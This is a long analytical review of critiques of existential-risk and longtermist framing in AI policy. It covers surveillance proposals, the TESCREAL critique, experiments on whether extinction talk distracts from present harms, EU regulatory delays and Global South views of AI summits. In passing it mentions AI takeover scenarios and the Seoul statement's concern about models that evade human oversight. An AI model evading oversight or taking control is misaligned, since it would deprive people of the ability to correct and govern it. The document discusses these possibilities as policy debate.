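Cremer and Kemp worry that a field with longtermist values will recommend remedies that do more harm than the risks they address. They cite Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future invention might by default destroy civilization. In response to that possibility, Bostrom discussed real-time surveillance of the whole world, including "freedom tags" that would film and record everyone. His proposal was conditional on such an invention being possible. But governments have often kept emergency powers after the emergency ended, and the threat of human extinction would be an especially persuasive reason to grant them.

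They also think the field treats technology as unstoppable. Their counterexample is weather modification, which the United States used as a weapon in Vietnam. A 1976 treaty seems to have largely ended further research on it. Assuming that technology is unstoppable turns attention to hazards, such as a dangerous machine, and away from the political and economic conditions that produce hazards or leave people exposed to them. This is a serious omission for anyone who sees injustice as the root of most disasters.

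They propose that researchers should:

- study the likelihood of extinction and catastrophe separately from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society;
- state the moral and factual assumptions behind their risk estimates;
- borrow better methods from climate science and disaster research, which look at vulnerability, exposure and bad responses as well as hazards;
- bring in people with different values and backgrounds, and put policy recommendations to deliberative assemblies of ordinary citizens.

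Separating likelihood from ethics would be easy and would help immediately. Democratizing judgement is harder to define. Ordinary citizens can weigh a surveillance law, but they can't easily review a technical paper, and future generations can't attend an assembly. A longtermist may reply that ignoring people because they haven't been born yet is undemocratic, but this assumes that possible people have a claim to be represented, which is part of the dispute.

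In her forum post, Cremer went further and called for breaking up the big funding bodies. She wrote that senior scholars had tried to stop publication, mostly because they feared funders would take offence, though she did not know whether the fear was justified. Several funders replied publicly that they would not hold the paper against anyone. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, offered to support more such criticism. Other commenters complained that the paper was too broad and asserted some claims without arguing for them. The funders' replies are reassuring about their intentions, but scholars who expect punishment will censor themselves even if nobody intends to punish them.

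### Do other outlooks lead to the same place?

One reply to Cremer and Kemp is that the case for preventing extinction doesn't depend on the unusual values. Someone might have no interest in posthumans or space, want the present number of people to go on living happily on Earth for another 100,000 years, and give each future person only 1% of the weight of a living one. At 73 years per life, nearly 1,400 times the present population would live during that period, so even at 1% they would count for about 14 times as much as everyone now alive. A person with these values would put a very high priority on preventing extinction and could support most of the measures Bostrom would take to prevent it.

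The reply succeeds for extinction, and the argument from present lives supports a similar concern without counting future people. The reply fails for stagnation because the person in the example wants 100,000 years of unmodified humans on Earth, which Bostrom's definition classes as a catastrophe if it means permanently giving up technological maturity. Cremer and Kemp anticipate something like this when they write that other moral theories have reasons to care about extinction but not, so far, to accept strong longtermism.

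Another reply accepts that the values are unusual but denies that this is a problem. Quakers are prominent in peace campaigns, and few people think those campaigns should recruit more military officers for balance. If each group works on what matters most to it, each may get more of what it wants than if every field mirrored the population. On this view, it is fine for total utilitarians to be common in existential-risk research, since they care about it most.

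This is a reasonable defence of who writes the papers. It gets weaker as the papers' proposals become law, because surveillance or a ban on a technology would bind everyone. Defenders can answer that parliaments consult many other groups, and that a citation from a prime minister does not amount to control over policy. The strength of that answer depends on how many other groups officials hear from when they first decide what counts as a risk.

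### The TESCREAL critique

Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", and the philosopher Émile Torres make a harsher argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism (here, a largely online community devoted to better reasoning), effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians, singularitarians and cosmists all expect technology to transform the human condition. Gebru and Torres argue that this set of ideas motivates much of the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. They trace the values behind these ideas to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They say that racism, ableism and other discriminatory attitudes therefore remain widespread among the people building AGI, and that these people use the language of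 "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability.

Bostrom's 2002 paper offers some evidence for the resemblance to eugenics, since it lists "dysgenic" pressure among its possible crunches. In this scenario, less intellectually gifted people have more children until the species becomes "less brainy but more fertile", which was a central fear of the old eugenicists. Bostrom played the danger down, noting that IQ scores had been rising for a century and that genetic engineering or other developments would overtake any such trend long before it mattered.

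An idea's origins don't determine whether it is true. Early statisticians included committed eugenicists, and nobody rejects the correlation coefficient for that reason. Similarly, whether a superintelligence might kill everyone doesn't depend on what the first people to worry about it believed. Origins can still be a reason to check for inherited bias, particularly in a word like "potential", which someone has to define. But the idea's history can't show whether discriminatory attitudes are common in AI companies. That would take evidence about the people who work there now and the systems they build.

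The acronym also groups together people who want opposite things. Some longtermists want to build superintelligence soon, and others would ban it. In its digest of the paper, the organisation Globaia notes that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views, and that many people who work on AI are unaware of any connection to them. Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should work on defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols, rather than try to build an all-purpose system. Many signatories of the call to ban superintelligence could agree, though for reasons that Gebru and Torres would dislike.

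### Which policies depend on the wide definition

Most of the public statements don't use the term "existential risk". The 2023 statement mentions extinction, and the 2025 red lines are a list of particular dangers. An official could often replace "existential risk" with "human extinction" throughout a policy paper without changing anything else, though in a few cases the choice of term matters.

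| Policy | If the aim is to avoid extinction | If the aim is to protect humanity's potential |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research and tests for dangerous abilities | Supported | Supported |
| Temporary pause on superintelligence | Supported if it lowers the risk | Supported if it lowers the risk and really ends |
| Permanent ban on superintelligence | Supported if it lowers the risk | Possibly a catastrophe in itself |
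| Safeguards against an AI-backed dictatorship that could last forever | Supported only if it makes extinction likelier | Supported |
| Space settlement and human enhancement | Useful at most as insurance | Part of the goal |

The difference between longtermists and most voters is clearest in the case of a permanent ban on superintelligence. Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing lists among the dangers of a pause that it might become permanent, so that superintelligence never delivers its benefits. Ord has warned that giving up technological progress would "ensure our destruction at the hands of natural risks", such as asteroids. But Cremer and Kemp cite a best guess for natural extinction of at most 0.05% per century. At that rate humanity could expect to last about 200,000 years. Most voters would find that acceptable, and only someone who counts the very distant future would call it a failure.

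However, longtermist values don't always favour technology. Bostrom also recalls his earlier finding that, counting all possible future people, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers existential risk, because the future it protects is so large. Cremer and Kemp complained that Ord's book recommended research on safe AGI rather than stopping or delaying AGI. Since then, the Future of Life Institute, which they included in their list of donors' projects, has called for both a pause and a ban. According to Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a global ban of unlimited duration, although they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. The same broad concern for the far future has led to calls both to build advanced AI carefully and not to build it, so longtermist values alone can't settle the matter.

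Defining the risk as extinction alone wouldn't remove longtermism from policy either. An official could adopt that definition and still rank the risk first because of the 10¹⁶ people who might live later. The definition determines which disasters count, but how far they outrank other problems depends on the weight given to future people. Someone who objects to that weight has to argue against it directly.

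Considering only extinction leaves out too much, including an AI takeover that people survive, which Christiano would still regard as terrible. *Existential risk is badly named*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests separating "extinction risks", which matter on most ethical views, from "stagnation risks", which depend on what one considers desirable. That is an improvement, but "stagnation" still groups two very different outcomes, since a dictatorship that nobody can remove is terrible for the people who live under it, including people alive today, while a technological plateau may be no hardship to anyone.

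It would be clearer to name the outcomes separately: everyone dies, billions die, people permanently lose the power to govern themselves, or technology stops advancing. Most people could then support action on the first three without others assuming they care about the fourth. Each outcome would also need its own probability. Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe this century includes futures with survivors, but Cremer and Kemp found that the media repeatedly reported it as the chance of extinction. His 10% estimate for AI, which Shulman and Thornley used in their cost-benefit test, is also for existential catastrophe, so part of it may cover futures in which people survive.

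## The charge that extinction talk sidelines present harms

Lists of possible catastrophes, however complete, leave out the people whom AI systems harm in more ordinary ways. Many AI ethics researchers think talk of extinction makes things worse for these people by using up attention, money and law-making time that could have gone to fighting discrimination, surveillance or fraud. This distraction argument is one of the most common objections to survival-first framing. Evidence could support or refute much of it, but it also has a moral part, which would hold even if extinction talk had diverted no attention.

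### The case for people already harmed

Gebru, Bender and their co-authors made an early version of this argument in their 2023 reply to the pause letter. They pointed to the exploitation of workers, mass data theft, the rapid spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted regulators to address these problems rather than imagined machine minds.

In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) retell a Buddhist story about a hare that feels a fruit fall on its head, decides the world is ending, and starts a stampede that nearly carries all the animals into the sea. Meanwhile, they argue, AI is already doing damage. In a preliminary study, GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment recommendations depending on a patient's race or gender. Biased programs influence policing, sentencing, hiring and student loans. A US court fined a lawyer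 $5,000 for a brief that cited precedents ChatGPT had invented.

These harms have a claim to attention for reasons besides coming first. The victims are real people who can describe what happened to them. Somebody chose to use the system, so a court can hold somebody responsible. A remedy is often known, such as testing a diagnostic tool on different groups of patients before a hospital buys it. Many victims also have little power. A company director who fears extinction can call a minister, but a claimant whom a program has wrongly accused of fraud usually can't, and depends much more on journalists and legislators taking an interest.

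Any of these harms looks small next to the death of everyone. Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, objects to that comparison in an interview excerpted in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. She argues that AI already threatens or damages the lives of low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people. In her view, waiting for a threat that includes "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that the earlier threats didn't matter until they reached that person. Her complaint is about fairness, and it could be correct even if an AI takeover is likely.

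Whittaker has also used the language of existential threat for a present problem. In *AI agents are an ‘existential threat’ to secure messaging*, Nolan (2025) reports that in November 2025 she used it to describe the threat that AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, could pose to secure messaging. An agent that answers someone's messages has to be able to read them, which undermines the point of encrypting them.

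Critics were still making this charge in late 2026. Lennard (2026) complained in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that a choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru called extinction claims overblown and accused company leaders of promoting their systems as superintelligent instead of discussing how unreliable the systems are.

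Some of these critics take catastrophe seriously. Jecker and colleagues recommend a "wide-angle lens" that considers extinction alongside other concerns. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, also accept that long-term risks deserve attention. By contrast, El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, wants governments to put observed risks, such as job losses and concentrated power, ahead of speculative ones, such as a misaligned superintelligence. That rule would always put extinction last, since nobody could observe an extinction and then act on it.

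Jecker and colleagues offer little direct evidence that extinction talk has diverted anyone from present harms. They cite a 2023 *Nature* poll of 1,600 scientists, in which 69% worried that AI tools would encourage reliance on patterns without understanding and 58% that they could entrench bias. But the poll was about AI in scientific research, so it is weak evidence of how respondents would rank extinction. If anything, it suggests that concern about ordinary problems was widespread in the year of the pause letter and the extinction statement.

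### What would count as crowding out

"Distraction" could mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence.

| What extinction talk might crowd out | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Public concern | People who hear about extinction worry less about present harms than similar people who don't |
| Research money | Funders move grants from present harms to extinction, or new donors choose extinction when they would otherwise have paid for work on present harms |
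| Media attention | Newsrooms cover present harms less when extinction is in the news, after allowing for other events |
| Law-making | Legislators drop, weaken or delay protections because catastrophe took up their time or goodwill |

Testing the charge requires comparing interest in present harms with what it would have been if people had talked less about extinction. Interest might double and still be lower than it would otherwise have been, and a fall in interest could have some other cause. Only public concern is easy to study experimentally, because researchers can randomly assign what people read.

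### Three experiments on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this charge with 10,800 people in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part more than once.

One group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. Another read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the writing consistent. Participants in the first study then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Those in the second rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how significant their impact would be, and those in the third rated capability,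 likelihood, and impact.

The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings. The adjusted *p*-value is roughly the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
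| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes in concern about immediate harm were positive, though most of those were too small to distinguish from chance. The changes should have been negative if extinction talk made people care less about present harms. In the first study, the extinction headlines clearly raised concern about immediate harm also, perhaps because they made people warier of AI in general.

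The exception was the second study, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. This is the effect Jecker and colleagues would fear, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The third study didn't reproduce it. Calculated from the unadjusted *p*-value, the true effect there was probably between −0.2 and +0.4 points, so a small drop remains possible but one of 0.42 is unlikely. However, the third study included no Britons, so it can't exclude a drop that occurs mainly in Britain.

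Participants in the third study also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd because existential harms could kill everyone. The scale may explain this, since someone who has given discrimination a 9 for impact can give extinction at most a 10. Unlike setting a budget, rating harms separately doesn't force anyone to choose between them.

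Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through an online panel and balanced them for ideology and gender, but the participants weren't a random sample of either country. Reading five headlines once is also very different from living through several years of coverage. Hoes spoke cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

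Some readers took the experiments to refute the distraction claim altogether, as in the blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human-like, is more accurate. It says the result counts against distraction in individuals but doesn't settle what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulation. For example, a minister may care as much as ever about biased hiring software and still give the only free place in the legislative timetable to another bill.

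### Which warnings move people

A concern can also lose out because it does little to motivate people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four random messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. A respondent therefore saw each message about three times on average.

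Messages about jobs scored highest and those about existential risk scored lowest. Messages about children also did well and were the most consistent. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, and its best rank was fourth of six, among people aged 18 to 24. This evidence suggests that campaigners against present harms have little reason to worry about losing public sympathy to extinction talk.

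The method measures which messages people prefer, not whether they would sign a petition or call a representative. Three messages also cover only a small part of what could be said on a theme. One unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the mental health average, which would otherwise have been about zero. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and many thought retraining was their own responsibility.

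Trippenbach and colleagues are themselves worried about catastrophe. They recommend that campaigners talk about jobs and children to create public demand for rules that would also reduce the larger risks. If campaigners take this advice, present harms will get more publicity because some people fear extinction. Whether the victims of those harms benefit will depend on the rules that follow. A law requiring AI models to be tested for bioweapon abilities would do nothing for a worker replaced by software, even if that worker's story helped to pass it.

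### Money and media attention

Critics often take the large sums given to AI safety as proof that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to safety research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Grants to AI ethics groups look small by comparison. In August 2023, for example, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI.

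These figures show what the funders value, but they don't show that one field took money from the other. Open Philanthropy might never have spent the $336 million on algorithmic bias otherwise. The Ford grant was nearly four times as large per year as a 2021 grant from the foundation to the same group. In November 2023, after months of headlines about extinction, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so those early figures don't rule out a later shift.

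The claim that extinction talk diverts resources from present harms is more plausible within effective altruism. Jecker and colleagues note that MacAskill concedes that longtermism favours moving resources from present concerns, such as the global poor, to preventing existential risk. They also cite the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, who asked why anyone following this logic would buy malaria nets when there was a robot apocalypse to stop. The people who lose most from AI safety funding could therefore be those at risk of malaria, who are seldom mentioned in debates about AI ethics. Testing this would require the records of donors who changed their priorities.

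The evidence on media attention is also weak. Web searches for algorithmic bias and AI ethics rose after extinction entered the news in spring 2023. In one statistical model, greater interest in existential risk was associated with somewhat less interest in copyright, somewhat more in the Algorithmic Justice League, and little change in most other topics. But ChatGPT had made people curious about almost every AI topic, and no simple model can fully separate that effect from the others. Searches also measure what readers look for, which may differ from what news outlets cover.

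Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. A present harm seems to have made the public far more curious about regulation than warnings of extinction did, though extinction may have dominated expert debate in 2023.

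### The argument premise by premise

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the distraction argument from newspaper articles, blog posts and a 2023 *Nature* editorial. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter.

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - it increases hype and investment;
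   - technology executives dominate policy debates while advocating self-regulation;
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
   - political leaders concentrate their legislative proposals on future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from those harms.

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each supposed effect of extinction talk exists, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would distract from present harms. Funding for generative AI nearly octupled from 2022 to $25.2 billion in 2023, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than extinction talk, since it could have produced both the investment and the fear. AI executives have great influence, but so do executives in industries such as tobacco and energy, who usually play dangers down. Companies also still respond to present harms that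 embarrass them. Google, for instance, withdrew an image generator in 2024 after it produced historically inaccurate pictures.

Most of this is persuasive as a reply to a confident causal claim, but it offers a plausible alternative explanation rather than a measurement, so it doesn't establish the opposite. ChatGPT could have started the investment boom, and warnings about all-powerful AI could have added to it. Whether companies gain from such warnings is a separate question, since they could gain without anyone neglecting present harms.

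Swoboda and colleagues note that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job losses. Politicians were evidently able to consider both present harms and catastrophic risk. A House of Lords committee thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from threats such as cyberattacks and child abuse material, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

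Those examples are now out of date. California has since adopted Senate Bill 53, which imposes duties on catastrophic risk, so the 2024 veto is no longer evidence that such bills fail. But legislators passed a law on companion chatbots in the same session that includes protections for children, so SB 53 didn't prevent them from acting on a present harm. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which was a setback for people worried about bias as well as those worried about catastrophe. He justified the move as removing barriers to American AI.

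Swoboda and colleagues are strongest on the second premise. They deny that attention and resources are always zero-sum, since one fear about a technology can make people more alert to others, and the first of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments gives this some support. They concede that trade-offs can occur. Someone worried about bias might want developers to spend their time cleaning training data, which someone worried about takeover might consider useless. Legislative time is also much scarcer than public concern. Voters can take on new worries without giving up old ones, but a committee that spends the spring on frontier models can't use that time for welfare fraud software.

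### What delayed Europe's protections

The European Union's AI Act is a more recent test of the charge. It sets rules for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit, education, public benefits and policing. Providers have to check the quality of their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. AI ethics researchers have spent years asking for protections like these, most of which were due to apply from August 2026.

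A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties. It came into force on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The package also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI-generated child sexual abuse material and "nudification" apps, which turn photographs of real people into fake nudes.

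A critic might notice that Europe's duties for the most capable general-purpose models, which extend to possible catastrophes such as loss of control, began on time in August 2025, while its rules about loan applications were late. If extinction talk had caused this difference, that would be good evidence that it crowds out attention to present harms in law-making.

The known reasons for the delay don't involve extinction risk. When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that the technical standards companies needed to comply were late, and that several countries had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the rules. It also presented the package as a way to cut costs and make European firms more competitive. Dozens of companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, had asked that summer for a two-year pause, complaining about the burden of regulation.

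Extinction talk could still have had an indirect influence, for example by drawing capable officials towards frontier models. But outside experts drafted the code of practice for those models, while Europe's standards bodies were responsible for the late standards, so the two jobs competed for few of the same people. Concern about economic growth explains the delay much better. It also helps explain why Trump revoked Biden's order and why Newsom, who cited innovation among his reasons, vetoed the 2024 bill. This concern has set back researchers in both AI safety and AI ethics, who may be wrong to see each other as the main competition.

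The nudification ban also complicates the contrast between present and future harms. European legislators acted quickly on a present harm that was easy to picture and that few respectable businesses wanted to defend. Someone unfairly refused a loan by a scoring program has also suffered a present harm but will wait until at least December 2027 for the new protections. That harm is harder to see, and preventing it costs many more companies money.

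### Neglect without distraction

Even if further research found no crowding out, Loi and colleagues would still object to the way longtermists rank problems. They argue that avoiding extinction seems a neutral aim because almost everyone agrees extinction would be terrible, but that putting it into a calculation with other aims favours whatever is easiest to count, such as future lives, over dignity and justice. They call this an "illusion of neutrality".

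Whether reducing extinction risk outweighs preventing present harms can depend on how many future people are counted. For example, a rule on medical AI might save 10,000 lives, while a safety programme that costs the same might reduce the chance of extinction by one in a million. Counting only the 8.2 billion people alive today, the programme saves 8,200 lives in expectation, so the rule is slightly better. If 10¹⁶ future people are also counted, as a longtermist might do, the programme saves an expected 10 billion lives, a million times as many as the rule. That is more than the number of people alive, so no protection for living people could match it.

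This supports Loi and colleagues' complaint that some longtermist methods are built to override other concerns, but it doesn't support rejecting every ranking that puts extinction first. If Christiano is right that the chance of a takeover within a year is closer to 10% than 1%, and a takeover would probably kill many people, preventing it might come first even when counting only people alive today. Loi and colleagues describe these calculations as multiplying low probabilities by huge populations, which doesn't fit that case well.

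Their point about rights applies however likely extinction is. If a biased program denies a woman parole, she has suffered an injustice, and lowering everyone's risk of extinction, including hers, doesn't make up for it. Governments accept this reasoning elsewhere. They argue about how much to spend on courts, but they don't cancel trials to fund hospitals, even when the money would save more lives there.

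Some researchers try to reconcile the two concerns by showing that present harms contribute to existential risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing AI systems can worsen other dangers to humanity by damaging society and politics. Loi and colleagues sketch a similar argument, in which human rights violations weaken democracy, weaker democracies fail to cooperate, and the world can't respond to an existential threat. They admit that this needs empirical research. If this argument is right, even someone who cares only about humanity's survival should give high priority to fighting some present harms.

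But this only helps people whose suffering contributes to a wider danger. Disinformation that destabilizes elections would qualify, while a biased parole decision might endanger only the prisoner. Whittaker's objection applies here too, because the prisoner's treatment would matter only once it threatened everyone else.

A government could avoid this by setting some protections before it ranks anything. It might put extinction first when allocating new research money and still guarantee everyone an explanation and an appeal when a program cuts off their benefits. Survival-first framing allows such guarantees but doesn't require them. A minister could sincerely care about people wrongly accused of fraud, and keep their problem in mind, yet repeatedly give the next free legislative slot to frontier models.

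## The charge that rich countries set the agenda, and divided views in the Global South

Most governments never have to decide whether to make frontier models their next legislative priority, because nobody in their country trains one. They are still affected by what a few foreign companies build and by the limits foreign governments place on it. Many people in the Global South (the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific) therefore see putting existential risk first as the agenda of countries that already have the technology. Others from the same regions think their governments worry too little about catastrophe.

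### How the complaint works

The complaint begins with who builds advanced AI. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), the United States and China have most of the advanced chips, computing power and AI capability, leaving many other countries dependent on technology they neither develop nor fully control.

The countries that build AI also have the most say over which of its dangers are taken seriously. Shortly before the first AI safety summit in 2023, Adan pointed out in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* that many important early talks had taken place in the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, where poorer countries have few seats or none.

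A remedy for those dangers can then hurt people who had no part in choosing it. Suppose governments feared that terrorists might use an AI model to design a virus, and so banned developers from publishing the weights of their strongest models, the files that let anyone run and adapt them. A hospital in Zurich would keep paying an American company for access, but a hospital in Lusaka that had planned to adapt a free model to Nyanja and run it on its own computers might have to do without.

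Meanwhile, poorer countries' own priorities have to wait. In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental body of developing countries, called AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South. It asked for compulsory sharing of technology, national control over the data that companies use for training, and a global fund to help pay for AI infrastructure. According to Third World Network, two coalitions of civil-society groups want a public computing facility that researchers in developing countries could use.

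According to *The Global South can shape AI in practical terms*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, "existential risk narratives dominate many international forums" and often overshadow AI's energy use, job losses, misinformation and the exclusion of people without digital access. The author supports continued research on frontier risks and objects only to how much attention they get. In *The AI Impact Summit 2026*, the Indian analyst Harsh Pant (2026) wrote that India wanted to move the conversation from "abstract anxieties" about safety to who benefits, who misses out and who sets the rules.

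The complaint is much stronger against some survival-first policies than others, because their effects on poorer countries differ greatly. Pant praises "small AI", cheap, multilingual systems for places with poor internet connections. A pause on training more powerful models would not affect those systems at first, but small models often inherit abilities from large ones, so a long pause would eventually hold them back too. Restrictions on open weights or chip exports would harm poorer countries sooner. But requiring a Californian company to test its newest model for weapons abilities would have almost no effect on a Zambian farmer.

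### What four summits put first

Four government summits since 2023 give some evidence about who sets the agenda. The first produced *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), and the second produced the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). *AI Action Summit* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) covers the third, held in Paris, and India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the declaration from the fourth.

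| Summit | Who signed | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Ministers from 27 countries and the EU | "Severe risks" from models that help people make chemical or biological weapons, or that evade human oversight |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Over 50 countries and the European Commission, but not the United States or Britain | Discussion of AI risks sidelined, according to Krishnamurthy |
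| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | None; the words "risk" and "safety" do not appear |

The early summits don't fit the simplest version of the charge that rich countries set the agenda. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda all joined the Bletchley Declaration, and all but Brazil joined the ministers' statement in Seoul. These governments were willing to say that AI might cause catastrophic harm. But Britain had chosen the subject at Bletchley, only three African countries took part, and the declaration committed its signatories to little.

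The governments at Bletchley also called human rights, fairness, bias and privacy critically important, and they welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity. But the joint work they planned was on frontier risks. Critics of survival-first framing could therefore find that the declaration acknowledged their concerns but that very little of the planned work addressed them.

Some countries had more say than others at the AI Seoul Summit (2024). Ten rich countries and the EU agreed the leaders' declaration, and poorer countries joined only the ministers' statement the next day. By then, inclusivity had become a stated priority alongside safety and innovation, and the ministers wanted safety tests to account for the world's languages and cultures.

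The AI summit in New Delhi had a much larger audience than the one at Bletchley and a different focus. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports about 100 participants at Bletchley and 600,000 in New Delhi, while an earlier Brookings commentary, *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), gives 300,000 for New Delhi. Twelve African countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but Nigeria, which had signed at Bletchley and Seoul, is not on the list. The declaration has seven themes, including access to AI, skills, science and energy efficiency, each with its own voluntary initiative.

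Catastrophe had already slipped down the agenda a year before New Delhi, in Paris, where France was the main host and the American vice president, JD Vance, complained of "hand-wringing about safety". The shift in New Delhi is therefore not clear evidence that rich countries had been setting the agenda, although it is roughly what one would expect if they had and a poorer country then got its turn. The move away from catastrophe also suited the United States at least as well as it suited the poorest country attending. The United States refused to sign the Paris statement but endorsed the one in New Delhi. According to Brookings, its representative there, Michael Kratsios, rejected global governance of AI and promoted American technology as a route to national independence.

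### Whom the change of subject helped

The New Delhi declaration does not mention human rights, bias or privacy, all of which appear in the Bletchley text. This suggests that warnings of catastrophe had not been keeping present harms off the summits' agenda. If they had, those harms should have received more attention once the warnings stopped.

Brookings called the New Delhi summit "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". Alanoca and Okolo saw it as a continuation of the Paris summit, with governments promoting innovation and their own national champions while paying less attention to safety and regulation. Technology executives appeared on the main stage, but the organizers left civil-society groups out of the main discussions. The dates also clashed with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away.

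Mahapatra (2026), in *India AI Impact Summit*, similarly found that people in New Delhi discussed "democratic AI" more as access to computing power and models than as a matter of rights. They said a lot about skills and opportunity but less about protecting workers or helping people a system had wrongly excluded.

A month before the summit, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, warned that Southern governments were "advertising their populations as a path to scale for AI companies". It argued that talk of the Global South as a single bloc hides rivalry between countries and inequality within them. It also doubted India's claim to offer a public-first alternative to the American and Chinese approaches. Google Pay and Walmart-owned PhonePe, for example, now dominate India's open payments system, which its promoters presented as a challenge to big technology companies.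 Automated welfare decisions have also denied some Indians their benefits.

AI Now also criticised the earlier summits, complaining that their formal commitments covered a narrow range of future risks from the most advanced systems and included much less on labour, competition and children's safety online. On this account, neither the safety summits nor the development summit did much for the people whom AI already harms.

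The New Delhi event did more than promote sales. Mahapatra describes tools for transcribing court hearings and translating public services into India's many languages. A woman who can finally read a court record in her own language benefits, whoever profits from the tool. The event also covered safety. Bengio presented his and his colleagues' latest scientific review, and several civil-society groups led discussions on testing new systems. But the declaration mainly promotes the spread of AI, which can help poor people without protecting those whom AI harms.

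### Southern researchers who fear catastrophe

Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, accept that AI might cause a global catastrophe and argue that Southern countries could help prevent one. They give several reasons:

- Developers might train a dangerous model in a data centre in one of these countries.
- Companies may rely on workers there to rate a model's answers during training.
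- Engineers there could adapt a powerful open model into a more dangerous one.
- Poorer countries have shaped international rules before, for example on climate change and on drug patents.

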